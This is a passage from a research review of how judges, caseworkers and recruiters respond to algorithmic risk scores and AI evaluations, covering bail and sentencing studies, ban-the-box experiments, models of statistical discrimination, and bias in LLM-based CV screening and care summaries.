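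Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. It rose by about as much for people arrested for minor offences who had no points. Judges were very unlikely to need the recommendation to know that these people were low risk.

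Albright also compared defendants just below and just above each cut-off. Their scores differed by as little as one point, but the judge heard a different label. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share who received lenient bail.

| Label the judge heard | Before the law: no recommendations | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" instead of "moderate" | 7.9 | 9.9 (both received the lenient recommendation) |
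| "Moderate" instead of "high" | 6.5 | 12.7 (only "moderate" received it) |

At the upper cut-off, the difference in lenient bail rates grew by 6.2 percentage points once the recommendation applied to only one side. Part of this growth may come from judges hearing the risk level more often, since they had probably not heard it in about a fifth of cases before the law. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself added 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is an increase of 30% to 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail just above the cut-off.

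The first row is more relevant to providers whose outputs only describe. Before the law, Kentucky gave judges no recommendations, yet a label of "low" instead of "moderate" was associated with a 7.9-point difference between nearly identical defendants. A label alone may therefore influence a judge about as much as a recommendation does. The estimates from before the law are less precise because they use only about three months of cases, but the gap persisted after the law, when judges received the same recommendation for defendants on both sides of that cut-off.

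Kentucky judges still ignored the recommendation in many cases, which they could do by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tool clearly recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. More lenient bail may have had so little effect partly because some defendants would have paid bail and left jail anyway.

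### Two randomised trials

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave commissioners the PSA scores and recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings. A reporter watched one commissioner deal with a man accused of attacking a woman and taking her phone when she called for help. The commissioner called the case "a close call" and decided to "go along with" the assessment (Associated Press, 2019).

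Such cases seem to have been a minority. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% of the time when they had. Where the system recommended cash bail, commissioners imposed it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% of the time after seeing it. Seeing the recommendations did not make their decisions more accurate.

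The final results are similar. Danser and colleagues report that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond with the PSA and 58% without it. Most of this difference came from cash bail of up to $500, which commissioners set in 30% of cases with the PSA and 19% without it. But the PSA made no significant difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The researchers suspect that the scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and estimate that the type of bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

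Judges in Utah departed from the system more often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges required cash bail when the system favoured release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA and 46.1% of all cases decided with it. Among only the cases where the system favoured release, judges required cash bail about 80% of the time when they had not seen the recommendation and 72% of the time when they had.

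These trials fit the conclusion of *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Some laboratory results look extreme by comparison, such as participants following recommendations 90% of the time when choosing job applicants. But both trials provided the scores and the recommendation together, so they can't show how much the scores alone would have influenced judges.

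### Race, age and uneven leniency

Even a modest effect can widen a disparity if it is larger for one group than another. In a 2024 version of the Kentucky study, Albright found that Black and White defendants with low or moderate risk levels received lenient bail at similar rates before the law. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and by only 9.4 for Black defendants.

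Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to receive lenient bail even if every judge had followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Judges may have taken a "moderate risk" score more seriously when the defendant was Black.

But most of the gap came from differences between judges. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few counties more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. It's unclear why these judges responded less, though differences between rural and urban counties may partly explain it. Getting each judge to treat Black and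 White defendants alike would therefore have closed little of the statewide gap. Persuading judges in the counties with more Black defendants to follow the recommendation would have closed more of it.

Virginia's judges see a sheet with the recommended sentence and, directly below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the sheets and ticks the box for nonviolent offenders who score below the cut-off. The score is on the pages behind this sheet. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the cut-off and found that those whose box was ticked were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people whose box was ticked.

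The researchers found no evidence that the system changed racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the system most. The Equal Justice Initiative, an advocacy group, reported that Black defendants in those courts became 4 points more likely to go to jail or prison than comparable White defendants, and that their sentences became 17% longer. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

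Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises a later study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The study found that judges refused the recommended alternatives more often when the offender was Black. Black offenders received alternatives 6% less often than similar White offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. This is compatible with the statewide result because Ho compared Black and White offenders under the system, while Stevenson and Doleac compared sentencing before and after its introduction. Judges may have treated Black and White offenders just as unequally beforehand.

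The effect on the gap between men and women also varies. Ho found that the recommendations narrowed the gap in Virginia. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a preliminary analysis of the Dane County trial, found some evidence that the PSA widened it there. Judges became more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores.

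### When people correct a score

Sometimes users depart from a score for good reasons. In Virginia, being young raises an offender's risk score, because young people reoffend more often. Judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia introduced the score, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation, so their discretion spared young offenders most of the score's effect. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

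The best-known example outside the courts is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone phones the county to report suspected abuse or neglect of a child, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which estimates from government records how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrules this.

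In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed workers. The share of reports leading to an investigation was 9 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. The gap would have been 20 points if decisions had followed the score alone. Workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

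This is good evidence that people can reduce a disparity in a score. But the comparison is with a fully automatic system, which the county didn't use, so it doesn't establish that Black families fare better than they would if workers had no score. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily fairer, since fairness depends on which children needed help, and the study's findings on accuracy were less clear.

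*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also studied this county, where a technical fault had caused the tool to display wrong scores for some families. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, which suggests that they noticed some of the mistakes. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

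Other users are much worse at this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. A provider that relies on users to catch its errors would need to know whether they can. A judge with a few minutes and a short file has much less information than a child welfare worker who has just spoken to the caller.

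### Trait scores in hiring

There is little evidence about how recruiters use personality and "fit" scores. Employers rarely publish their hiring data, and the audits of language models from 2025 and 2026 mostly test the scores rather than how recruiters use them. The best field studies are older and concern tests for low-paid service jobs.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test of personality, thinking skills and suitability for the job. Managers saw each applicant's result as green, yellow or red. New employees stayed about 15% longer once the firms used the test. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available, but the more often they did so, the sooner their new employees tended to leave. Managers therefore seem to have overruled the test partly out of bias or error. But the study measured how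 long people stayed, not whether the colours helped or harmed particular racial groups.

In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) studied race in hiring at a national retailer that replaced informal hiring with a personality test in 1,363 stores. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the test made no measurable difference to minority hiring, and both minority and majority employees stayed longer. Managers' informal judgements had probably already disadvantaged minority applicants about as much as the test did. Using scores that differ on average between groups therefore doesn't necessarily make hiring more unequal, though it may preserve an existing inequality.

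A large 2025 experiment comes closer to the division of labour that providers describe. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a person, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The AI only conducted interviews, while human recruiters evaluated them and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers, and more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Recruiters also gave more weight to a separate standardised test when the AI had done the interview, so a system that only gathered information still changed how people weighed other evidence. This could affect groups unequally if their test results differ, but the main results concern applicants as a whole.

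AI systems can now also estimate personality from a photograph. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) applied such a system to the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 people with business degrees. The estimated traits helped predict their business school's rank, their pay and their seniority about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. An employer could easily present such estimates as neutral descriptions of applicants.

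The scores probably don't describe personality very well. The underlying method comes from Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), who trained a neural network on photographs and personality questionnaires from about 12,000 volunteers. The correlation between the network's estimates and people's answers averaged about 0.24, so the estimates accounted for roughly 6% of the variation. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The Reanimation of Pseudoscience in Machine Learning*, argue that research of this kind revives physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face.

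The link with pay doesn't show that the score measures character. If managers promote people who look confident, a score based on looks will predict promotion even if it is unrelated to character. An employer who used the score would then repeat the managers' preference while believing that the score measured a trait. Guenzel and colleagues warn that using these estimates to screen applicants raises serious concerns about statistical discrimination and personal autonomy. Their study examined people's careers and did not observe recruiters using the scores, so how much weight recruiters would give them is unknown.

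### How a score becomes a verdict

A risk score usually predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Imai and colleagues point out that people often read a high enough score as a recommendation to intervene, although it doesn't show whether intervening would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of arrest if the judge releases them without conditions. Cash bail would lower the chance to 10% for one and leave it at 40% for the other. Both have the same risk score, so a judge who reads 40% as "set bail" will treat them the same way.

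Bands and colours make this reading easier. Kentucky's officers could have told judges that a defendant had 6 points, but they said "moderate", so someone with 6 points sounded the same as someone with 13. A recruiter who sees an applicant marked in red can guess, without training, what the supplier thinks of that applicant. Layout can have a similar effect. A Virginia judge who looks only at the first sheet sees the advice in the tick box but not the score behind it.

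Sorting applicants by score creates a cutoff even if nobody chooses one. Suppose 240 people apply for a job, 120 from each of two groups, and the groups' average conscientiousness scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations, as in the earlier example. The software lists the highest scores first. The recruiter has time to read 40 profiles and rejects the other 200 applicants without forming an opinion of them. About 24 of the 40 will be from the higher-scoring group and 16 from the other. If the software listed applicants in the order they applied, and that order were unrelated to group, the recruiter would read about 20 from each.

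These design choices matter more when people have less time. Bail hearings often last less than five minutes, and judges told the researcher Esthappan that the scores made their work more efficient, according to a news report on the site Techyes (2024). The judges also thought about their reputations, and often deferred to the score when they believed a charge came from poverty or addiction, because a mistake in such a case carried little risk for them.

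Albright offers a simple model of how blame can change decisions. Say that a judge's only costs are to reputation. Requiring money leads to detention with probability *s*, because some people can't pay, and detaining someone costs the judge *D*. Releasing someone without payment leads to a new crime or missed court date with probability *p*, which costs the judge *M*. The judge will require money if *pM* is greater than *sD*, that is, if

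*p* > *sD* / *M*

Suppose half of defendants can't pay bail and a judge considers a bad release five times as bad as a detention. The judge will then require money bail from anyone with a risk above 10%. If the legislature recommends release, the judge can point to the law when something goes wrong. If this halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%, although the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

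A description might also protect judges from blame. Virginia has a separate score for people convicted of sexual offences. Its guidelines use the score only to permit longer sentences for those with high scores, and don't advise judges to be lenient towards the rest. Yet after the state introduced the score, the average sentence for people convicted of sexual offences became shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest one possible reason, which is that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already thought appropriate.

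Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. The number of defendants who committed crimes or missed court changed little, so the stricter decisions seem to have benefited the judges more than public safety.

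## Does leaving out the evaluation make room for the user's own bias?

If a profile doesn't indicate whether an applicant would suit the job, the recruiter has to judge that. A recruiter who is unsure may fall back on beliefs about people of the applicant's race, sex or age, so withholding the evaluation could lead to more discrimination than providing it. The hotline experiment was a poor test of this danger, because its participants showed no significant bias when they decided without AI.

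### Why noisy information gives stereotypes more weight

Statistical discrimination, in which people judge individuals partly by their group's average, doesn't require disliking the group. People rely more on the average when their information about the individual is less reliable.

Suppose a recruiter believes that conscientiousness averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B. Within each group, people's true levels have a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10. The recruiter sees a score for each applicant, equal to the true level plus a random error. Given these beliefs, the best estimate of an applicant's true level is

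estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average

*w* = variance of true levels / (variance of true levels + variance of the error)

One applicant from each group scores 70. If the error has a variance of 25, *w* is 0.8, and the recruiter estimates 68 for the applicant from group A and 66 for the one from group B. If the error has a variance of 300, *w* is 0.25, and the estimates are 62.5 and 55. A recruiter who interviews everyone with an estimate of at least 60 would invite both applicants in the first case but only the one from group A in the second. Without a score, the estimates would differ by the full 10 points.

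The calculation is the same whether or not the belief about the groups is true. American law generally doesn't accept a true belief as an excuse. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could not base a pension plan's terms on the prediction that women live longer than men, although the prediction was well founded.

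### Laws that hide criminal records

The best evidence on what employers do when they have less information about applicants comes from "ban the box" laws. These laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, but employers can still check later, for example after an interview or a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped the laws would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

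For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly White name, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. Employers who asked about records called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without one.

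*Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy experiments, gives the callback rates at companies that had to remove the question. The last column shows the rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for White applicants.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.93 |
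| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 0.70 |

The overall callback rate for Black applicants barely changed, but the rate for those without a conviction fell substantially. White applicants with a conviction gained substantially, and Black applicants with one gained much less. Employers seem to have assumed that White applicants had clean records and that Black applicants might not. Agan and Starr also tracked companies that had never asked about records, so they could subtract any change in callbacks unrelated to the law.

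The gap had been small while employers could see who had a record, so a general dislike of Black applicants is an unlikely explanation. But employers also weren't guessing accurately who had a record. Having a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet employers called back invented applicants with a GED as often as those with a diploma. Agan and Starr conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of how much conviction rates differ by race.

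It is less clear whether the laws also reduced employment among Black men. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) used the Current Population Survey, a national survey, to compare employment before and after places adopted such laws between 2004 and 2014. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. The fall was smaller where more of the population was Black, perhaps because employers there had little choice but to hire Black workers. It was larger when unemployment was high and employers could be more selective.

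Later studies cast doubt on this estimate. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws. They found a similar fall in the Current Population Survey but no significant effect in the much larger American Community Survey. They couldn't fully explain why the surveys gave different results.

Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. For young Black men without a degree, they estimated a fall of three to four points up to 2014, a rise of two points after that, and no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and it was implausibly large for such narrow laws. Kaestner and Wang also point out that the laws are hard to enforce. In 2016, about a fifth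 of businesses in the Minneapolis area still had the forbidden question on their forms.

These studies are compatible with the callback experiment because they measure a later outcome, employment across whole labour markets. Someone who doesn't get a callback from one employer may find a job with another, and many employers may have ignored the law or been willing to hire people with records. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that employers used race in place of the missing record, but weak evidence that this reduced Black employment.

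The same pattern appears with other kinds of information. According to the economics site EconoFact, when laws stopped employers from checking credit histories, the rate at which Black job-seekers found work fell by 7% to 16%. When employers could test for drugs, employment of low-skilled Black men rose by 7% to 30%, probably because those who didn't use drugs could now prove it.

In a series of posts that ends with *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III*, the law professor Noah Zatz argues that employers' racial stereotyping is to blame for the harm, not ban-the-box laws. That is a good point about blame, but it doesn't make the harm less likely. A provider that wants to prevent discrimination still needs to know how users will react to missing information.

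### When a retail chain added a test

A national retailer's personality test, which left minority hiring unchanged, is a closer parallel to an AI evaluation than a criminal record is. Before the test, managers had only a short paper form and an interview. The test gave them each applicant's percentile and a colour, and the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone marked red. Fewer than 1% of the people hired with the test had been marked red.

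The stores adopted the test at different times between June 1999 and June 2000, so *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004), the working paper behind the study, compares stores that already had it with stores that were still waiting. On average, Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below White applicants, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below, but the test changed each group's share of new hires by less than half a percentage point. Black and White employees hired with the test both stayed about 23 days longer than those hired without it, and the average stay was about 174 days.

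The test hurts a group only if it is less favourable to that group than the managers' own judgement was. Autor and Scarborough simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased interviews and tests, and only the one in which both were unbiased matched the data. If managers had favoured White applicants and the test had been fair, the gap between White and Black shares of employment should have narrowed by about 4 percentage points, which didn't happen.

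This argument uses how long people stayed to measure how good they were at the job. But Black employees might have left sooner because managers treated them worse, in which case the interviews and the test could have shared the same bias. The researchers also had no record of who applied before the test was introduced, so they had to assume that the racial mix of applicants at each store stayed about the same.

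The estimates also indicate how much a test can reduce reliance on group averages. In the simulation, true ability has a variance of 0.29, the error in the interview 0.45 and the error in the test 0.71. Under the formula above, a manager with only the interview should give the group average a weight of 61%. Extending the formula to include the test reduces this to 49%. If two applicants performed equally well but their group averages differed by 0.19, the manager's estimates of their ability would differ by 0.12 without the test and 0.09 with it. So even a fairly weak test helps strong applicants from a low-scoring group, but only modestly.

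### Is a hidden verdict like a hidden fact?

A criminal record is a fact about an applicant, while an evaluation is partly a conclusion from facts. If a profile contains everything a recommendation would be based on, and the recruiter can combine those details as well as the system can, leaving out the recommendation removes no information and gives the recruiter no new reason to rely on group averages. But few recruiters can weigh dozens of details consistently for 240 applicants. For most of them, the recommendation would add information, and hiding it would leave them with a less reliable picture of each applicant.

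The effect also depends on what the user had before. Ban-the-box laws took away information that employers were using. A provider that sends profiles to a recruiter who previously had only CVs is adding information, even if the profiles contain no advice. If the profiles are accurate, this should reduce statistical discrimination. The studies of hidden records are therefore a reason to worry about removing evaluations that users already have or would otherwise get, but not a reason to think that a description is worse than nothing.

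In one respect, hiding an evaluation may be riskier than hiding a fact, because it also lets users change their standards from one applicant to the next. A recruiter can excuse 14 months out of work for a man and hold it against a woman, even when both profiles are complete. A system that scored both gaps the same way would make this harder to do without noticing. Ban-the-box studies don't test this because they examine what employers assume about missing facts.

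A field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci comes closest to a direct test. Evaluators rated women lower than men when they couldn't see AI scores, and showing the scores closed the gap. The researchers calculated that the AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it led to less gender diversity than hiring without AI. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), a later experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. These results depend on the particular tools, and the audits of language models found many that treat groups differently.

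### A neutral prediction and a prejudiced user

Even a user who reasons perfectly can keep a prejudice if the output has no bearing on it. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) prove this in a formal model in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. They compare a prediction that takes group membership into account with one that leaves it out.

The model makes these assumptions:

1. The user has to estimate something about a person, such as their skill, and wants the estimate to be accurate.
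2. The user knows which group the person belongs to, and believes that the groups differ more than they really do.
3. The prediction is the average result of similar people in past data, and the data are unbiased.
4. The user combines prior beliefs with the prediction in the statistically correct way, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

Suppose a recruiter believes that men average 70 on a skills test and women 60, when the true averages are 66 and 64. A prediction that leaves out sex is 65 for everybody. This matches the recruiter's belief about the overall average, so the recruiter has nothing to correct and still expects men to score 10 points higher. If the prediction were 68, the recruiter would raise both estimates by the same amount, because a single average for both sexes contains no information about the difference between them.

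A prediction that includes sex would be 66 for men and 64 for women. Let δ be the gap that the recruiter believes in, Δ the true gap, and *m* the number of people of each sex in the past data. Let σ² be the variance of individual results, and τ² the recruiter's uncertainty about each group's average. On average, the gap in the recruiter's estimates becomes

(σ²δ + *m*τ²Δ) / (σ² + *m*τ²)

With σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and *m* = 20, this is 3.3 points. The table compares the recruiter with a fully automatic system that uses the prediction as its estimate.

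| Gap between men and women | Prediction without sex | Prediction with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0 | 2 |
| Recruiter who sees the prediction | 10 | 3.3 |

A prediction that leaves out sex gives the smallest gap when the system decides automatically but the largest when this recruiter decides. The recruiter's gap is then no larger than without any prediction, but it is three times as large as with a prediction that includes sex. Gillis and colleagues prove that, with enough past data, the same reversal between the two predictions occurs for a wide range of beliefs. Including the group then also makes the user's estimates more accurate, so fairness and accuracy don't conflict.

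The result depends heavily on the user's mistaken belief. If the recruiter began by believing that men and women were equally skilled, then by the same formula, including sex would create a gap of 1.7 points. The proof also doesn't cover a recruiter so certain of a prejudice that no data could change it. If the past data underrate women, the recruiter can learn a new prejudice from a prediction that includes sex. And someone who simply prefers to hire men has no false belief to correct. Gillis and colleagues add that users may not understand a complex model well enough to learn from it, and that there may be legal and ethical reasons to exclude protected characteristics.

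Both of the model's predictions are non-evaluative, so it isn't an argument for recommendations as such. It shows that a description can counteract a stereotype only if it contains information about whatever the user is wrong about. A more precise measurement of each applicant could also counteract the stereotype, without any mention of sex, because a recruiter who trusts the measurement needs group averages less.

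Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed the maths scores of test-takers whose age, sex and education they could see. They also saw an average score for other test-takers, either for men and women combined or only for those of the same sex as the test-taker. With combined averages, participants on the whole guessed higher scores for men, although the women had done better. With separate averages, their guesses for men and women did not differ significantly.

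This fits the model's prediction, but apparently for a different reason. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw combined averages rated them about equally. They misjudged how age and education relate to maths scores for each sex, rather than expecting less of women in general. The separate averages made guesses about these matched men and women more accurate, but also widened the gap between the guesses for men and those for women. The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary.

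### One biased evaluation can reach many users

An evaluation can be biased too. As with the hotline's flags and recommendations, the outcome depends on whether the user or the system is more biased, but the user's bias also depends on how good the description is. If both groups really average 55, the recruiter who believes that group A averages 60 and group B 50 is mistaken. With the noisy score, this recruiter's estimates for two applicants who both scored 70 were 7.5 points apart, so adding an overall assessment would narrow the gap as long as it underrated group B by less than 7.5 points. With the more accurate score, the gap was only 2 points, so an assessment with a bias of 3 points would widen it. The better the description is, the less biased an evaluation has to be to make users fairer.

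A biased evaluation is more dangerous when many employers use it. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about one in ten million. If they all follow one system that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, all ten reject the same one in five. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but they now fall on the same people, who have none of the ten employers left to apply to.

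Real employers aren't independent, though. The companies that stopped seeing criminal records seem to have shared a stereotype, so a Black applicant without a record could lose out at many of them. A shared system is also easier to correct than the judgment of every hiring manager, because its provider can test one model on thousands of matched applications and fix it for every customer, as the maker of the hospital tool partly did.

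Leaving out the evaluation is therefore riskier when the remaining description is thin or unreliable, users can see or guess each person's group, and they hold strong stereotypes about the trait that matters. Hiding names and photographs might reduce this risk without adding an evaluation, but only if the rest of the profile doesn't indirectly reveal the group. Including an evaluation is riskier when users are already fairly even-handed, the system has learned from prejudiced decisions, or most employers in a field buy the same product.

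A provider can measure the bias in its own evaluation before selling it, but it usually can't measure its customers' bias unless they report whom they interviewed and hired. Without those records, a provider that removes its recommendations can't tell whether it has made its customers' decisions fairer.

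## What happens when another AI system reads the description?

A recruiter who reads that an applicant left a job after four months can phone the applicant and ask why. If software passes the same fact to a second AI system that turns it into a score, the applicant may never get a chance to explain. The providers' third premise assumes that the user weighs the description independently, but here the second system scores it first, and a person may see only the resulting shortlist.

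### From a CV to a shortlist

Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe such a chain in *AI Hiring with LLMs*. They divide CV screening among several "agents", which are language models with different instructions.

1. The extractor turns the CV into fields such as skills, work experience and education. It may also infer skills that the applicant didn't name.
2. The evaluator looks up the employer's criteria and awards up to 4 points for work experience, 2 each for skills and education, and 1 each for basic information and the applicant's self-evaluation.
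3. The summariser consists of three agents, playing a chief executive, a technology chief and a personnel manager, who discuss the scores and write a report on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses.
4. The formatter writes the scores as a row of numbers, such as 1.0, 1.5, 3.5, 0.8 and 1.5, which a ranking program can read.

This applicant has 8.3 points out of 10. If an employer interviews the top 40 of 240 applicants and the fortieth has 8.4, this applicant could lose an interview because the extractor missed a single skill.

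Only the extractor's output is close to non-evaluative. A company that sold just the extractor could truthfully say that its product doesn't judge anybody, but the product would still affect the scores. When Lo and colleagues removed the extractor from the system running on DeepSeek-V3, the correlation between the system's scores and those of personnel professionals fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.65, among candidates whom the professionals had rated near the top or bottom. The CVs hadn't changed, so the difference came from how the extractor had laid out the facts.

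Lo and colleagues consider it an advantage that recruiters can review each step without reading the original CV. But a recruiter who works this way may notice an odd score and still miss a job the extractor left out.

The scoring model also needs a standard to judge by, which in this system can include patterns from the CVs of outstanding past candidates. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), another screening system, gives its scoring model written criteria and a few labelled sample CVs. An employer's earlier preferences can therefore affect the score even if the extractor has described everyone neutrally.

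### What summaries leave out

Social workers in England write accounts of the help older people need, and councils use these accounts when they allocate care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 accounts from a London council and made two versions of each, one about a man and one about a woman with the same needs. Language models then summarised both versions.

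Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did. For men, Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had had "subsequent health complications".

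The models rarely invented illnesses. Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms, which gave almost 1.6 million chances for error, and found 18 inventions. The differences came mostly from what the models left out. A council could therefore check the woman's summary line by line, find every statement true, and still underestimate her needs.

Rickman didn't test how the summaries affected decisions about care. A social worker who visits the woman may discover what the summary left out, but a second model that ranks people by urgency has only the summary. Both Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, so the contrast between them is more informative than the size of Gemma's bias. Two models can differ greatly on the same task, and a council can find this out before it chooses one.

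*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that summaries of CVs also sometimes differ by the applicant's apparent race, but almost never by apparent gender. For the model Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of the statistical tests showed a difference between racial groups.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect a second model's scores. They put names typical of eight groups, defined by race and gender, on 1,073 invented CVs and had four models write nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences changed little when the name changed. The assessment usually changed little too, but occasionally it changed a lot. For one chief executive application, a version with an Asian woman's name mentioned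 "the ability to direct staff", while the version with a Black man's name listed "staff management" as experience.

Two models then acted as judges and scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. With a pass mark of 6, if *k* of the eight versions of an application pass, the share of pairs of names with different outcomes is

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28

If six versions pass and two fail, for example, the outcome differs for 12 of the 28 pairs, or 43%. The table gives the average over 5,000 applications that Gemma had summarised.

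| What the judge read | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The whole CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| All four sentences | 4.4% | 4.4% |

These results partly support the providers. Most of the instability came from the evaluative sentence, so leaving it out should make a chain more consistent. But the researchers didn't test a judge that saw only the three factual sentences, and judges that read the whole CV scored some racial groups consistently higher than others. Judges that read only the evaluative sentence showed almost no such pattern. They might pass an applicant under one name and reject the same applicant under another, but an audit that compared selection rates across groups wouldn't detect this inconsistency.

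Part of this instability has little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the evaluative sentence, running the model again with the same name also greatly altered it. An employer can therefore generate each summary twice to find many of the unreliable ones, without knowing anyone's race or gender, and have a person review those applications.

### Why verdicts built from facts can be harsher

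A common way to turn descriptions into decisions is to detect certain facts and apply a rule to them, such as "if the dog is large, it may not live in the building". In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that this gives different results from asking someone whether the dog breaks the rule, although logically the results should be the same.

The researchers wrote four fictional codes covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 people labelled every item under each of two conditions. One group saw no rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. The other group saw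 the rule, said whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to report the feature when judging a violation. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among the meals whose features people disagreed about most, this rose to 63%.

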